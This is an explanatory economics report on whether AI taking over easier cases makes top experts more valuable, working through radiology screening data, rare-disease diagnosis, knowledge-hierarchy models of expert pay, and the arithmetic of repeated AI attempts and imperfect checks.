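# Does Automating the Easier Cases Make Top Experts More Valuable? AI and the Rents of Expertise

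## What does the argument claim, and what is an expert's rent?

Experts often work on problems of the same type that vary greatly in difficulty. Artificial intelligence (AI) now solves a growing share of the easier ones, and economists disagree about what this means for the few people who can solve the rest. Some argue that these people become more valuable because they can spend all their time on problems no one else can solve. Others argue that AI erodes the scarcity that employers and clients were paying for. They disagree partly about facts, such as how many hard problems are waiting to be solved, and partly because "valuable" has several meanings. It can refer to what an expert produces in an hour, what the expert earns in a week, or how far those earnings exceed what the next most capable person could earn.

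In this report, a top expert is one of the few people who can solve the hardest cases in a field. The easier cases are those that less skilled people or AI can solve reliably.

### From a 25-second reading to a 20-year search

Medical diagnosis shows how wide the range can be. Breast screening is near the routine end. Healthy women have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two years, and two radiologists read each one. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026), in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, reported that the median reading in Norway in 2024 took 25 seconds. The readers sent 7.2 percent of examinations to a consensus meeting. Of the women screened, 3.2 percent were called back for further tests and 0.63 percent were found to have cancer.

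Even these quick readings vary in length. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers about 462,000 women in Germany, where software marked 57 percent of the mammograms as normal. Radiologists who used the software spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram marked normal, 30 seconds on an unmarked one and 99 seconds on one that set off an alert.

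Far beyond these are the patients whom specialists have failed to diagnose. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme for such patients, had evaluated 2,799 people by January 2024 and diagnosed 766 of them, or 27 percent, according to *Prevalence of Individuals With Multiple Diagnosed Genetic Diseases*. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes another 376 cases that specialists had already reviewed without finding a diagnosis. One patient's muscles began to weaken when she was nine, and she learned the cause, a very rare genetic disease, about a week before her 28th birthday.

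### Marginal product, skill premium and rent

An expert's marginal product is the extra output from one more hour of the expert's work. It can differ a good deal from the expert's average output per hour. A surgeon may do very valuable operations all week and still have only paperwork to fill an extra hour.

A skill premium is the percentage by which more skilled, schooled or experienced workers out-earn others. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, estimated one for the United States. They measured the expertise of 303 occupations by how specialised the vocabulary in their task descriptions is. Occupations that score one standard deviation higher pay 16 to 31 percent more, after adjustment for schooling and broad type of occupation.

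An expert rent is the part of an expert's pay that exists because few others can do the work. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor compared air traffic controllers with crossing guards. Both jobs are necessary and prevent collisions, but the median controller earned $132,250 in 2022 and the median crossing guard $33,380. Most controllers could step in as crossing guards, while hardly any crossing guards could work as controllers.

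The size of a rent depends on the alternative. The idea comes from David Ricardo's account of farmland in *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. He imagined three grades of land that yield 100, 90 and 80 quarters of corn for the same labour and capital. Once farmers need the worst grade, which earns no rent, the best land earns a rent of 20 quarters and the middling land 10. If some improvement then raises the yield of the worst land to 95 quarters, and that land is still free and plentiful, the rent on the best land drops to 5 quarters even though it still yields 100.

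Tom Cunningham's *Knowledge-Creating LLMs* (2026) applies similar logic to knowledge (LLMs are large language models, the AI behind chatbots). In its simplest model, L people can all make a single good, each using the best recipe they know. The best producer's recipe takes c₁ units of labour per unit of the good, and the second-best producer's takes c₂. The best producer hires everyone else, but competition from the second-best producer limits the best producer's profit to (1/c₁ − 1/c₂)(L − 1). This profit depends on the gap between the two recipes, so it disappears if everybody learns the best one. Total output stays the same, because it depends only on the best recipe.

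For an expert, the corresponding comparison is with the next-best solver, the person or machine that would take the case if the expert did not.

### The argument in five premises

The case for top experts gaining from automation runs as follows.

1. The time of top experts is scarce.
2. Easier cases use up much of that time.
3. AI takes over the easier cases.
4. Top experts spend the freed time on harder cases.
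5. Harder cases are worth more per hour, and nobody else can solve them.

It follows that an hour of a top expert's time becomes more valuable.

Autor and Thompson argue that, across a whole occupation, automating the simpler tasks makes the remaining expertise more valuable and raises wages, while automating the expert tasks does the reverse. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, offered a looser version, saying that if AI does 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The economist Joshua Gans took this as a starting point in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. Amodei's claim is weaker than the one about top experts because it is about everyone and does not require that only a few people can do what remains.

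Expert time is short in medicine. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* puts the United Kingdom's shortfall of radiologists at 30 percent, with an estimated 330,000 X-rays waiting more than 30 days for a report. This is a shortage of radiologists in general, though, and the argument depends on a shortage of the best ones. Catherine Brownstein of Boston Children's Hospital, who worked on the 376 unsolved cases, addressed that narrower point when she said in OpenAI's account that "the bottleneck is time."

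Easier cases may use less of that time than their number suggests. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* argues that radiologists must spend most of their time on normal chest X-rays, because only 1 to 20 percent show anything wrong. But easy cases also take less time each. In the German study, 59 percent of the mammograms in the AI-assisted group were marked normal. Eisemann and colleagues measured mean reading times of 39 seconds for these and 67 seconds for the others, which implies that those marked normal took roughly 46 percent of the reading time.

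In Norway the gap between counts and hours is much wider. Hovda and colleagues estimated that about 494,000 readings took 6.5 work-years in 2024, even with each reading rounded up to a full minute. Following up the roughly 7,800 women whom the programme called back took 6.2 work-years. Screen-reading made up 9 percent of the radiologists' workload at the country's breast centres, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would free 4.5 percent. For these specialists, the premise that easier cases take up most of the week is close to false, at least for screening.

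The evidence that AI can take such cases is stronger. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, AI support cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent while the cancer detection rate rose 29 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz (2025) concluded from published studies that AI could clear up to half of screening mammograms and up to 40 percent of outpatient X-rays with no human reader. For other scans, such as CT and MRI, he assumed only 3 percent and called even that speculative.

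*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) reports pay data for over 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance professionals who train and evaluate AI systems through the platform micro1. Those in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarcity of credentials earned premiums of 35 to 50 percent, while those on commodity tasks earned almost no premium. These figures fit the premise that harder work is worth more, but they don't separate the difficulty of the work from the rarity of the worker's qualifications.

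### A forty-hour week

Suppose an expert works 40 hours a week, 30 on easy cases worth $100 an hour and 10 on hard cases worth $1,000 an hour, and is paid the full value of the work. The expert earns $13,000 a week, an average of $325 an hour. Then AI takes over all the easy cases.

If hard cases are plentiful, the expert fills all 40 hours with them at $1,000 an hour, and weekly income rises to $40,000. If only ten hours of hard cases are available each week, the expert still earns $1,000 an hour but makes only $10,000 a week, which is $3,000 less than before.

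To calculate the rent, suppose many people can do the easy cases as well as the expert, so the expert earns no rent on them. Suppose also that the next-best solver produces and earns $400 an hour on the hard cases. The expert's rent is then $600 for each hour spent on hard cases.

| | Value per working hour | Weekly income | Weekly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $325 | $13,000 | $6,000 |
| AI takes easy cases, hard cases plentiful | $1,000 | $40,000 | $24,000 |
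| AI takes easy cases, only 10 hours of hard cases | $1,000 | $10,000 | $6,000 |

With only ten hours of hard cases, the expert's value per hour triples, income falls by almost a quarter and the rent stays the same. So it is true both that AI has made this expert more valuable and that it has made the expert poorer. The rent can also shrink while the expert produces just as much per hour. If the value the next-best solver produces rises from $400 an hour to $900, the expert's rent falls from $600 an hour to $100. If nobody else can solve the hard cases, which is the fifth premise, the whole $1,000 an hour is rent.

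The expert needs 13 hours of hard cases a week to earn as much as before. That number is low because hard work is worth ten times as much as easy work. If hard cases paid only 50 percent more, the top of the range in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, the original week would bring in $4,500 and the expert would need 30 hours of hard cases to match it.

Experts may also have to lower their fee to sell more hours of hard work. In the original example, an expert who fills all 40 hours with hard cases still gains as long as the fee stays above $325. That requires fairly elastic demand. If the elasticity is constant, each 1 percent cut in the fee must bring in at least about 1.23 percent more hours of hard cases. Gans includes the elasticity of demand among six questions that anyone forecasting AI's effect on an occupation has to answer. If AI takes over document review, lawyers may put more care into strategy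 and attract more clients, or there may be less legal work and fewer lawyers doing it.

The five premises don't explain why the expert in the example spent 30 hours a week on cases worth $100 an hour if hard cases worth $1,000 an hour were plentiful. If they were, something must have tied the easy work to the hard. In screening, radiologists have to read the normal mammograms to find the others. Rules can have the same effect, as in the German programme, which requires two readers for every mammogram. When easy and hard work are tied together, one more hour of the expert's work brings the usual mix of cases and has a marginal product of $325, which AI raises to $1,000 by doing the sorting. If nothing tied them together, the expert more likely spent those 30 hours on easy cases because the hard ones had run out. One more hour was then worth $100 before AI and is worth nothing afterwards, even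 though the average value of the hours worked has tripled.

Radiology gives some idea of how demand might respond. Langlotz projected that AI would cut radiologists' hours by 33 percent within five years, with a range of 14 to 49 percent. Langlotz also expected growth in imaging to more than make up for the cut, since the number of cross-sectional scans had nearly doubled in a decade. This projection is reassuring about jobs in radiology, but it is weaker evidence about top experts because much of the growth could consist of easy scans that AI will also read.

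AI can also create work for experts. Hovda and colleagues calculated that if AI raised the share of women called back in Norway from 3.2 to 5.5 percent, follow-up would take 10.8 work-years instead of 6.2. That increase of 4.6 work-years exceeds the 3.3 that AI would save on reading. But the extra hours would be worth little if most of the additional women were healthy. The need for experts is plainly large in the hardest cases. According to OpenAI, roughly half of people with rare diseases remain without a genetic diagnosis after extensive testing. Experts earn money from this work only when an insurer, a hospital or a grant pays for the search.

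### Where the objections fall

The premise that top experts are scarce (1) fails if AI helps many more people qualify for their work. Autor hopes for this outcome and cites nurse practitioners, who now diagnose and prescribe as only doctors once did. In Autor and Thompson's model, whether this happens depends on which tasks the machines remove. Premise 3 is doubtful if AI keeps sending cases back to experts, or if experts must check its answers, because the easier cases then still take up their time. Premise 4 fails if there are too few hard cases or too few people willing to pay for them.

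Most of the remaining objections concern the claim that nobody else can solve the hard cases (5). Where a failed attempt has only minor consequences, weaker solvers can keep trying until one of them succeeds. Another member of the expert's team might also have found the answer. And AI may solve some of the hard cases too. When researchers gave the 376 unsolved cases to OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, its leads helped physicians establish diagnoses in 18 of them, although other clinicians had already diagnosed seven of those without the research team's knowledge. Newer models had overtaken o3 Deep Research by the time the study appeared.

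## How do experts' earnings change when AI takes the easy cases and refers the rest?

Organisations kept easy cases away from their best people long before AI. A junior lawyer works on a case first and takes it to a partner only after getting stuck. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) quotes Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions." In such organisations, AI mostly replaces the expert's helpers, since the expert has little easy work left to give up. Whether the expert gains then depends on what the helpers cost and how good they were.

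### Trying cases to find out how hard they are

Economists call this arrangement a knowledge hierarchy. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production*, showed that it is a natural way to organise work when it is hard to match problems with the people who can solve them. Clients would take hard cases straight to an expert if they could recognise them, but often nobody can tell which cases are hard until someone has tried them. So production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems, try every case first, and pass the rest to specialists. An expert without helpers can spend most of the week on cases worth $100 an hour while cases worth $1,000 an hour are waiting, because the two look the same at the start.

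Hierarchies widen the differences in both knowledge and wages compared with an economy in which everyone works alone, according to Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*. In a hierarchy, an expert's knowledge applies to many people's cases, while workers who can ask for help have less reason to learn. Garicano and Hubbard, in *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, fitted that model to the earnings of American lawyers and estimated that hierarchies raise the industry's output by at least 30 percent. The estimate depends on the model being right, although the earnings and staffing patterns they found were generally consistent with its predictions.

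### What an expert earns when machines try first

Ide and Talamàs add AI to this framework. In their model, pursuing a case takes one unit of time, say a day. A solved case is worth 1, whether it is easy or hard, and an unsolved case is worth nothing. A person's knowledge is the share of cases that person can solve. Knowledge is nested, so someone who can solve 90 percent of cases can solve every case that someone at 80 percent can.

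Suppose a machine can solve a share *a* of cases and an expert can solve a larger share *z*. Each referral takes up a fraction *h* of the expert's day, whether or not the expert finds the answer. The expert's pay then follows in four steps.

1. A machine refers a share 1 − *a* of its cases, which costs the expert *h*(1 − *a*) of a day. A fully occupied expert can therefore support 1/(*h*(1 − *a*)) machines.
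2. Between them, machine and expert solve a share *z* of the cases, so the team produces *z* per machine.
3. Each machine rents for *a*. Compute is plentiful in the model, so some machines have no expert to work with and produce *a* on their own. Their owners cannot charge more than that and need not accept less.
4. Competition between firms passes everything that remains to the expert.

The expert's pay is therefore (*z* − *a*)/(*h*(1 − *a*)). This is the number of referrals the expert handles in a day, 1/*h*, multiplied by the share of them the expert can solve, (*z* − *a*)/(1 − *a*).

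If each referral takes a fifth of a day, an expert handles five a day. The table compares an expert who can solve every case with one who can solve 95 percent.

| Share of cases AI solves | Machines per expert | Pay of expert who solves all cases | Pay of expert who solves 95% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 25 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| 90% | 50 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

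The first expert solves all five referrals however good the AI is. The second always fails on the same 5 percent of cases, but as AI removes the easier ones, these rise from 10 percent of referrals to 25 and then 50. The gap between the two experts widens because the second solves a smaller share of referrals. If the second expert is the next-best solver, the first expert's income stays the same, but the rent in it grows fivefold.

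By the same arithmetic, nearly all other experts lose, because anyone who can't solve every case earns less with each further improvement in AI. The loss is small for someone who can solve 99 percent of cases, whose pay falls from 4.9 to 4.5 across the three rows. But each percentage point of knowledge is worth five times as much in the last row as in the first, so small differences in knowledge between specialists become large differences in pay.

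### Why the arrival of AI can still raise top pay

The table compares better AI with worse AI. Comparing AI with no AI gives a different result, because human helpers are expensive. Someone who can solve 90 percent of cases alone is useful as a helper and could also act as an expert for weaker helpers, so firms compete for such people. When referrals take little time, everyone earns more than they could produce working alone.

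To gauge the size of this effect in the model, suppose again that *h* = 0.2 and that knowledge is spread evenly across the population, as it is in Ide and Talamàs's illustrations. Without AI, the best expert works with the best helpers, about 50 people who can each solve 90 percent of cases. The team solves every case, but each helper earns 0.963 a day, which leaves the expert only 1.86.

An AI that can solve half of all cases is a much worse helper, so the expert can support only ten machines. Those ten yield 10 solved cases and cost 5 to rent, so the expert keeps 5. Top pay nearly triples even though the team is smaller and less knowledgeable. The increase depends heavily on how long referrals take. With *h* = 0.5, the value in the paper's illustrations, top pay rises only from 1.58 to 2.

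Ide and Talamàs describe two opposing effects on the earnings of the most knowledgeable people. These experts lose because they now work with less capable helpers, and gain because they keep a larger share of what the team produces. Ide and Talamàs prove that the gain always exceeds the loss at the very top, as long as referrals are quick enough and AI cannot solve everything.

This is a firmer but narrower basis for the claim that top experts gain from automation than the observation that AI frees their time. In this model, the best expert gains only once, when machines that cost no more than the value of their output replace people who cost more than the value of theirs. Later improvements in AI do not increase that gain.

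### Basic and advanced AI, workers and advisers

For everyone below the top, the effect of AI depends on how much it knows. Ide and Talamàs call AI basic if it knows as much as someone who was a helper before AI arrived, and advanced if it knows as much as someone who was an expert. Basic AI makes routine work cheap, which raises the demand for people who can handle referrals, so the best human helpers become experts. Advanced AI makes expert advice cheap, and the least knowledgeable experts move into routine work. In both cases, people who know exactly as much as the AI lose, because they can earn no more than it costs to rent a machine.

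Basic AI tends to harm the least knowledgeable workers. It competes with them, and the best experts stop working with them and work with machines instead. Once AI is good enough, these workers gain from having a cheap source of help.

All this assumes autonomous AI, which can handle a case by itself. For technical or legal reasons, some AI can only advise a human who does the work. Ide and Talamàs find that advice-only AI helps the least knowledgeable most, while the most knowledgeable do better with autonomous AI. The model gives the following daily earnings when *h* = 0.2 and knowledge is spread evenly. Human helpers in this example can solve up to 90 percent of cases, so AI that can solve 92 percent counts as advanced.

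| | Person who solves no cases alone | Expert who solves 95% | Expert who solves all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.71 | 1.25 | 1.86 |
| Autonomous AI, solves 50% | 0.42 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Autonomous AI, solves 92% | 0.74 | 1.88 | 5.00 |
| Advice-only AI, solves 92% | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.33 |

The last two rows describe AI with the same knowledge. The best expert earns 5 when the AI can work by itself, but 1.33 when it can only advise, which is less than with no AI. In the advice-only case, about two-thirds of the population take their questions to the AI, whose advice is free because idle compute is plentiful. The human experts are left with helpers who rarely need advice and earn almost as much as they produce. The expert at 95 percent becomes one of those helpers.

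Advice-only AI hurts the best experts in some versions of the model and helps them in others, but they never gain more from it than from autonomous AI. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, since a ban on independent work leaves some compute idle. A regulator who requires a human to carry out every case would therefore narrow pay differences but reduce output. Most real systems fall between advice-only and autonomous AI. Ide and Talamàs mention the legal AI tool Harvey, which reviews documents and analyses contracts but cannot argue in court.

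They also point to some early signs that firms treat AI as a basic worker. Berger and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, job postings fell for white-collar roles that require little knowledge and rose for those that require a lot, such as executive positions. In investment banking, Beane and Anthony observed junior analysts working less with senior partners as AI took over tasks the two groups used to share. These patterns fit the model but only weakly support its claim about top pay. That claim depends on a fall in what the best experts pay for help, which neither study measures.

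### What the formula leaves out

As AI improves, an expert needs more new cases to stay busy. If the AI solves half of all cases, the expert needs ten new ones a day, and if it solves 90 percent, the expert needs 50. Ide and Talamàs assume there are always more opportunities than people and machines can pursue. If only ten cases a day arrived for each expert, the better AI would refer just one of them, and the expert's work would be worth at most 1 a day instead of 5. This is the shortage of hard cases that undermines premise 4 of the original argument. Ide and Talamàs also consider an economy where compute exceeds the supply of opportunities. There, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, while the most knowledgeable still work on what it cannot solve.

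The formula also holds *h* fixed, which assumes that a referral takes just as long no matter how many easier cases AI has removed. This seems doubtful, because radiologists in the German screening study spent about six times as long on mammograms that set off an alert as on those marked normal. If the referrals that remain after AI improves take twice as long, top pay falls from 5 to 2.5.

Experts may still have to spend time on cases that AI solves, for example to sign them off. *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (2026) models managers whose AI handles routine coordination while some important decisions still need a person. The number of subordinates per manager rises towards a fixed limit, whereas in Ide and Talamàs's formula the number of machines per expert grows indefinitely as AI approaches perfection. If the limit on subordinates is the same for all managers, pay gaps between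 them may widen for a while but eventually close.

Even a small requirement of this kind changes the result for top experts. Suppose the expert must spend one hundredth of a day supervising each machine, in addition to handling its referrals. The expert who can solve everything then earns about 4.5 when AI solves half of the cases, 4 when it solves 80 percent and 3.3 when it solves 90 percent. Top pay now falls as AI improves, because the expert spends more of each day supervising work that was already correct.

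Other assumptions matter less for the basic pattern. The main model allows only two layers, but the most and least knowledgeable gain under the same conditions in hierarchies with more layers. AI can sometimes harm the best experts if referrals take nearly as long as new cases. When knowledge is evenly spread, this becomes possible once *h* reaches 0.75. The best experts also lose if AI can solve every case they can.

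### Cases that waste an expert's time

Knowledge in this model is nested, so AI removes only cases that experts could have solved and always leaves them with a harder mix. Real AI systems are more uneven, and they solve some problems that good specialists cannot. Ide and Talamàs (2026) model this unevenness in *The Turing Valley*, where each case requires two kinds of knowledge and AI is stronger than humans in one and weaker in the other. They also assume that a referral takes a human as long as a new case, so a person handles one case a day with or without AI. AI can therefore raise the value of human time only by changing which cases people see or by contributing knowledge they lack.

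Suppose a human and an AI face 100 cases. Both can solve 20, only the human can solve 30, only the AI can solve 30, and neither can solve 20. The human working alone solves 50 percent. If the AI goes first, it refers the 50 cases it can't solve, and the human solves 30 of those, or 60 percent. The human's success rate rises because the AI removes 30 cases the human would have spent a day each on without solving, and only 20 the human would have solved.

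When compute is plentiful, the human's pay equals their success rate on the cases the AI refers, which is 0.6 here. The AI refers half of its cases, so each human works with two machines. Together they solve an average of 1.6 out of every two cases. Renting the machines costs 0.5 each, which leaves 0.6 for the human.

If AI then learns to solve 10 cases that nobody could solve before and 2 that only the human could, it refers 38 cases and the human solves 28 of them. The human's success rate rises to 74 percent. If AI instead learns to solve 10 of the cases only the human could solve and none of the others, it refers 40 and the human solves 20. The rate falls to 50 percent, and the human would do just as well working alone.

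Human pay rises whenever AI takes over a larger share of the unsolvable cases than of the cases only humans could solve. In the first example, it took half of the unsolvable cases and a fifteenth of those only humans could solve. This gain does not fit the usual distinction between AI that replaces people and AI that makes them more capable. The human never solved the ten unsolvable cases that AI took, and no longer spends time on them. Ide and Talamàs show that a similar gain can arise when humans try the cases first and pass their failures to machines.

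Medicine offers a plausible example. Specialists at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network diagnose about 27 of every 100 patients they evaluate. Suppose AI alone could diagnose 20 of the 73 patients they don't. The specialists would then see the remaining 80 patients and still diagnose 27, or 34 percent. Each evaluation would be worth more, even though the specialists' skill hadn't changed.

This works only if the AI recognises its own failures. In both of Ide and Talamàs's models, whoever attempts a case finds out whether the attempt succeeded. An AI that gives a confident wrong answer does not refer the case, so someone has to check the cases it appears to have solved. *The Turing Valley* also assumes that all humans have the same knowledge, so it explains how an hour of human time can gain value, but not why a top expert's hour should gain more than another expert's.

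### When people and AI can combine what they know

An AI and a human might together solve some cases that neither can solve alone, because the AI has enough of one kind of knowledge and the human has enough of the other. The difficulty is combining the two, which Ide and Talamàs call knowledge integration. Knowledge integration makes human work more valuable at any given level of AI, but it also changes which improvements in AI are good for people.

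Suppose the human and the AI can combine their knowledge to solve 15 of the 20 cases that neither could solve alone. With the AI's help, the human now solves 45 of the 50 referred cases, or 90 percent. Then the AI improves as before, taking over 2 cases the human could solve alone and 10 that neither could. If the team was already solving those 10 jointly, the human now solves 33 of the 38 remaining referrals, and the rate falls to 87 percent. Without integration, the same improvement raised the rate from 60 to 74 percent.

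Ide and Talamàs prove that this holds generally. When integration is perfect, progress in the kind of knowledge where AI is weaker always lowers human pay, because it removes only cases where the human was useful. Progress where AI is already stronger raises human pay with or without integration. With partial integration, the effect is a weighted average. In the example, the improvement still raises pay if the team solves fewer than about 81 percent of the cases that require both kinds of knowledge.

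How well people and AI combine their knowledge in practice is still an open question. In a March 2026 interview, the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI tools had been "really bad at creating sort of partial progress", meaning that they tended either to solve a problem outright or to leave little for a human to build on. If that remains true in a field, experts there have more to gain from AI that improves in general. They also have more reason to maintain knowledge in which AI already surpasses them, because they must solve some referred cases entirely by themselves. If people and AI could combine their knowledge perfectly, that knowledge would be redundant.

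### Why a narrowing gap can mislead

Researchers often measure the human contribution by comparing the performance of people using AI with that of AI alone. In the original 100 cases, the team solves 80 and the AI alone solves 50, a gap of 30. After the first improvement, the team solves 90 and the AI alone solves 62, so the gap narrows to 28. Fewer cases now need a human, but the human's success rate on referrals has risen from 60 to 74 percent, so a day of human work produces more.

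When the AI goes first, the human works only on the cases it fails, so the human's marginal product is the gap divided by the AI's failure rate, or 30/50 before the improvement and 28/38 after it. The gap alone would be the right measure if the human and the AI always attempted the same case at the same time. Adding a human to a machine would then yield 0.3 extra solved cases a day, less than the 0.5 the human could solve alone.

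Ide and Talamàs apply this to an experiment by Merali, who had more than 500 professionals complete consulting, management and data-analysis tasks with one of thirteen AI models. Larger models did better on their own, while the performance of people using them stayed comparatively flat, so the gap between the two narrowed. Ide and Talamàs are right that a narrowing gap need not mean human work is worth less, but their formula suggests it may have lost value here. The share of referrals on which the human fails equals the team's failure rate divided by the AI's, so human work gains value only if the team's failure rate falls by a larger percentage than the AI's. If the AI improves and the team does not, the value of human time falls, as it did when AI took ten of the human's cases and the team remained at 80. The formula fits the experiment only loosely, because Merali's professionals worked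 with AI on whole tasks and did not receive only its failures.

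## Does the best expert matter more when a problem allows only one attempt?

In Ide and Talamàs's models, a solver either can or cannot solve a given case, so a second attempt never helps. Much expert work is less predictable. A mathematician may fail with one approach and succeed with the next, and a language model that gets a question wrong may get it right when asked again. A weaker solver can therefore make up for lack of skill by trying more often when failures do little harm, but if a failure is permanent, the client gets only one attempt and has good reason to choose the best solver available.

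### How many weak attempts replace a strong one

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. One attempt by an expert who succeeds 60 percent of the time is therefore no more likely to produce a success than three attempts at 30 percent, nine at 10 percent or 92 at 1 percent, but more attempts don't help if *p* is zero.

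The expert can also try again, and each of the expert's attempts is still worth about 2.6 attempts with a 30 percent chance of success, however many the expert makes. Under these conditions, a top expert is equivalent to a larger quantity of ordinary labour. Sherwin Rosen's theory of superstar pay makes the opposite assumption, that several mediocre performances do not add up to one outstanding one.

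The number of AI attempts needed to match one expert attempt limits what the expert can charge. Suppose an AI attempt costs $1 and succeeds 1 percent of the time, and anyone can immediately see whether it worked. A client who makes up to 92 attempts, stopping at the first success, has the same 60 percent chance of success as the expert and spends about $60 on average. No client would pay the expert more than that. If checking each attempt costs $20, the limit rises to about $1,250 after subtracting the cost of checking the expert's answer, although the expert is no better than before.

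A problem is one-shot when nobody can undo or repeat a failed attempt without unacceptable expense or harm. Suppose a successful irreversible operation is worth $100,000 to the patient. One surgeon succeeds 60 percent of the time, and another, who charges $5,000, succeeds 30 percent of the time. The better surgeon's extra 30 percentage points are worth $30,000, so the patient would pay that surgeon up to $35,000. If surgeons could repeat a failed operation without harm, the better one could charge only about $10,000, because two $5,000 attempts by the other surgeon would bring as many successes on average.

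A court trial is close to the surgical case, because an appeal rarely reopens all the evidence. A mathematical proof or a computer program is usually at the other extreme, since a failed draft wastes only the effort of writing and checking it. Many problems fall in between. A lawyer, for example, can draft twenty closing arguments but deliver only one. More drafts make it likelier that a good one exists, but someone still has to identify it.

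### Problems that defeat every attempt

The formula assumes that failing once doesn't make a solver more likely to fail again on the same problem. A solver that succeeds 60 percent of the time on half of all problems and never on the rest averages 30 percent. With three attempts it solves only 47 percent of problems, compared with 66 percent for a solver that has a 30 percent chance on every problem. More attempts can never take the first solver past 50 percent. Retries eventually replace the expert on the half it can sometimes solve but don't reduce the need for one on the other half.

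In a knowledge hierarchy, such retries act like an improvement in the AI, because they let it reliably solve cases that it would otherwise solve only sometimes. If the extra compute costs almost nothing, then by Ide and Talamàs's formula, this lowers the pay of every expert who can't solve all cases and doesn't change the pay of an expert who can.

Repeated attempts can let a weaker language model outperform a stronger system, but they help less on harder problems. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9 percent of a set of software problems with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time solved 43 percent with one attempt. If all the problems had been equally hard for DeepSeek-Coder, five attempts at each would have been enough to reach 56 percent. It needed far more because some problems were much harder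 for it than others.

The same shortfall appears in mathematics. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examined an older, small model that solves an average competition problem 27 percent of the time. The formula predicts that ten attempts will solve 96 percent of the problems, but they solved 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that uneven difficulty always causes a shortfall. For a given average success rate, a solver matches the formula's prediction only if its chance of success is the same on every problem.

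Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain why progress is so slow. On any single problem, the chance of continued failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts. Across a whole set, the share of problems still unsolved after *n* attempts can fall much more slowly, as *n*^(−*b*), because nearly impossible problems come to make up most of what is left. For large *n*, this happens if, and essentially only if, the density of problems with success chance *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero.

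For example, suppose the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, which gives *b* = 1. After *n* attempts, a share 1/(*n* + 1) of the problems remains unsolved. Nine attempts reduce this share to a tenth, and 99 reduce it to a hundredth. If every problem had a 50 percent chance, seven attempts would leave fewer than one in a hundred unsolved.

Repeated failure also helps to identify the problems that need an expert. In the same example, after *n* failed attempts at a problem, the next attempt has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of success. If each attempt costs $1 and an expert charges $60 for a 60 percent chance of success, the client should switch to the expert after 98 failures. This assumes that the expert still succeeds 60 percent of the time on problems that 98 attempts have failed to solve, which is optimistic if the same things make problems hard for people and machines.

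Different models tend to fail on the same problems, which limits the benefit of using several. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between two small models' success rates across the competition problems. Mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points, compared with the 5 it would have added if their failures had been independent. In another benchmark, 26 of the 500 software problems went unsolved by all 175 systems that developers had submitted.

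Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) measured how much repeated attempts help on 290 difficult mathematics problems. GPT-5 solved 29 percent of them in one run and 46 percent in at least one of 32 runs. The second run added 5.4 points, while the last sixteen together added 1.5. Epoch AI then had the model try ten of the unsolved problems 100 more times each, and it solved none. Pooling the runs of all available models raised the share solved to 57 percent, and Epoch AI guessed that the share would stay below 70 percent even with unlimited runs.

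Newer models passed that level. In June, Digital Applied (2026) reported scores of about 87 percent for the leading models on a corrected version of the same problems. The corrections account for some of the rise, but The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* describes a similar advance on a separate, harder set, where the new model solved four problems that no earlier model had. A solver with a different range of abilities can solve problems that the old one would not solve with more attempts, which is also the reason to bring in a human expert.

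The divide is even sharper on open research problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on 68 unsolved conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. An early version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them in all ten of its attempts at them. It resolved three more in some attempts but not others, and it failed to resolve another 56 in 172 completed attempts. A first pass through the list cost roughly $20,000 and resolved two conjectures within the budget. Reaching five cost over $220,000. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a single release of proofs from an OpenAI model, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

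### When nobody can tell which attempt worked

Retries are useful only if someone can recognise a success. Suppose a check passes every correct answer and also 5 percent of wrong ones, and the client accepts one of the answers that pass. With enough attempts, at least one answer will pass, so the success rate approaches the share of correct answers among those that pass. If a solver has a 1 percent chance of being right on each attempt, 100 attempts yield on average one correct answer and about five wrong ones that also pass.

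| Chance per attempt | Attempts needed to match a 60% expert, perfect check | Highest possible success rate, check passes 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | 90% |
| 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 1% | 92 | 17% |
| 0% | No number is enough | 0% |

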